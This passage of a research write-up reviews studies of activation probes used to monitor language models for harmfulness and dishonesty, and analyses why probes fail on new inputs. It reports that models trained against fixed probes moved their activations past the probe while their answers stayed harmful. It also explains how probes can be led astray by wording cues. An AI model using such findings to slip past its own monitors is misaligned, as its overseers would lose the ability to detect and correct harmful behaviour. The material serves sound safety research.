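*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this on two models that readily answered harmful requests and on Qwen3-14B, which often lied under pressure. It compared a linear probe with a 16-faced polytope whose ReLU encoder allowed its boundary to curve. At each training step, the model wrote answers, and training pushed the activations from those answers to the safe side of the boundary.

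When the probes stayed fixed, the activations moved across the boundary but the answers remained harmful. The probe loss fell to zero, while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened with every type of probe, so using a more complicated shape did not prevent it.

When the researchers kept updating the probes, the models' behaviour improved. The share of honest answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 47% to 63% with a linear probe, 70% with the curved polytope and 75% with a polytope that had no encoder. Harmfulness also fell, but the models almost never refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were garbled.

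The researchers also found that new linear probes trained on the improved models could still read the property in held-out examples from the same source.

| Model and property | Before | After training against a linear probe | After training against a curved polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

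These AUROCs show that training against a curved boundary didn't make the property detectable only by a curved monitor. But they were measured on a fixed set of texts that the improved models hadn't written. A model could still represent harmfulness clearly when it reads text but in a way the probes miss when it writes, so the result is only moderately reassuring.

### Wrong shape, wrong data or missing information

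A monitor can fail on new inputs because its boundary has the wrong shape, because its training data put the right kind of boundary in the wrong place, or because the activation lacks the necessary information. If the shape is wrong, a more flexible monitor might do better with the same training data. If the data are wrong, the same kind of monitor should work once it is trained on suitable examples. If the information is missing, neither change will help.

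Unrepresentative training data can make a probe fail even when a flat boundary could separate the classes perfectly. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures how dangerous the subject is and the second measures harmful intent. In the training data, harmful requests average (4, 1) and everyday ones average (0, 0). A probe along the difference between these averages, (4, 1), scores them 17 and 0, so a natural threshold is 8.5. A legitimate question about malware, at (4, 0), scores 16 and triggers a false alarm. A probe along (0, 1) with a threshold of 0.5 would classify all three correctly, but the training data give no reason to choose it.

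Schwarz's results fit this explanation well. Curved probes and small neural networks trained on the same broad data flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones. Schwarz then trained probes on matched pairs for three models. These probes, including the linear ones, had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs. They also scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two further sets of pairs, so they hadn't merely memorised the first set.

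Other results are consistent with this. Training on long prompts cut an attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%. As few as 32 examples from the target dataset improved the probe for high-stakes conversations. After a model had learned to evade a fixed probe, a new probe could still detect harmfulness.

But new training data may only postpone the failure. A word-count classifier fell to an AUROC of 0.54 on Schwarz's pairs after broad training, but scored 0.95 after training on matched pairs. Adding activations to such text classifiers did not improve them further. So the pairs must contain clues in their wording, and the retrained probes may have learned those clues rather than intent. If so, another change in wording could make them fail again.

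The best evidence that a probe can have the wrong shape comes from how it combines tokens. Switching from one attention-weighted average to the highest-scoring ten-token window cut the misses on long attacks from 88% to 3%, without training on any long examples. Both designs use the same activations, so this is little evidence about the shape of a concept in activation space. The evidence for wrong shape is weaker for single activations. On the reworded prompts, linear and neural probes both had a median AUROC of 0.81, though the neural probes caught somewhat more harm at the same false alarm rate.

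Missing information is the hardest explanation to establish, because a better probe might always find information that others didn't. Llama Guard 3 caught more of the reworded harmful prompts than the linear probe did, so the text contained clues the probe missed. But the probe read only one token's activation and was trained on far fewer examples, so the clues may still have been somewhere in the model.

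In some cases, though, the activations certainly lack the information a monitor needs. A language model computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so the activation can't reveal what the user will ask next. If a hired security tester and a thief send exactly the same messages, the model computes the same activations for both, so no monitor that reads only those activations can tell the two users apart, whatever its shape or training data. Schwarz suggests checking authorisation separately. Anthropic does something similar by offering vetted users Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards.
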